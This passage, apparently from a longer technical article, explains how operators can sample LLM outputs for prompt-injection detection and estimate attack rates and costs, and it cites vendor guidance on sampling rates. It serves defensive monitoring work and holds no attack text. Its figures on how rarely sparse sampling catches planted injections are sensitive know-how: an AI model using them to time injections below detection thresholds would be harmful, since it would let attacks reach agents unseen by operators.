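Sampling can also supply the number that the rule for when a check pays lacks. After people have reviewed the flags, an estimate of the attack probability is

*p* ≈ confirmed attacks / (outputs sampled × *r*)

The raw flag count can't be used to estimate how common attacks are. If 8 in every million outputs are attacks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 1.0006% of outputs, and nobody could distinguish that from the 1% it would flag if there were no attacks.

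If an operator uses a judge with 70% recall to check a sample of 100,000 outputs and confirms no attacks, the true attack rate is probably below about 43 per million (3 divided by 70,000, at 95% confidence). At $0.0003 per check, the judge costs $30. Reviewing its roughly 1,000 false alarms takes about eight hours, so the labor costs several times as much as the computation. If the break-even rate is 200 attacks per million, the operator can skip the check on this content for now, but at a break-even rate of 1.4 per million, the sample is much too small to show whether skipping is justified.

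The estimate also depends on knowing the detector's recall, which an operator can't measure from a sample of flagged texts. The count will miss injections in a style that the detector never recognizes. Having people read some unflagged outputs partly addresses this, but at a few attacks per million, they would have to read for a very long time to find one.

### Sampled checks in production

Several monitoring products support this kind of sampling. Braintrust's *How to detect and test for prompt injection in production LLM apps* (2026) describes running an injection detector on logged traffic and leaves blocking to a separate guardrail. It recommends scoring 1% to 10% of logs in high-volume applications and 50% to 100% in low-volume or critical ones. At a 1% sampling rate, the detector assumed above has a 0.7% chance of detecting a single attack.

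Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* lets an operator choose a sampling rate and start from a ready-made prompt injection template. Microsoft lists safety evaluation of sampled production traffic under monitoring. LangChain gives 10% as an example sampling rate for controlling the cost of its evaluators, though not specifically for injection.

All of this guidance comes from companies that sell the tools. Few operators have published the rate at which they sample their own traffic for injections and the attacks they have found, so nobody outside the vendors can say how well the method works in practice. The products also leave some work to the operator. Braintrust's alerts, for instance, respond to individual flagged records and don't compare rates over time, so an operator who wants to notice a rising attack rate has to send the alerts to another system.

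Random sampling is probably most useful on content that is otherwise exempt from screening. Suppose an operator exempts 500,000 outputs a day from an internal database but screens a random 2% of them for $3 a day. If attackers manage to plant injections in one output in 10,000, 50 attacks arrive each day, and a detector with 70% recall should catch one within a day or two. By then about 70 attacks will have reached the agents, but the operator will know that the exemption is no longer safe.
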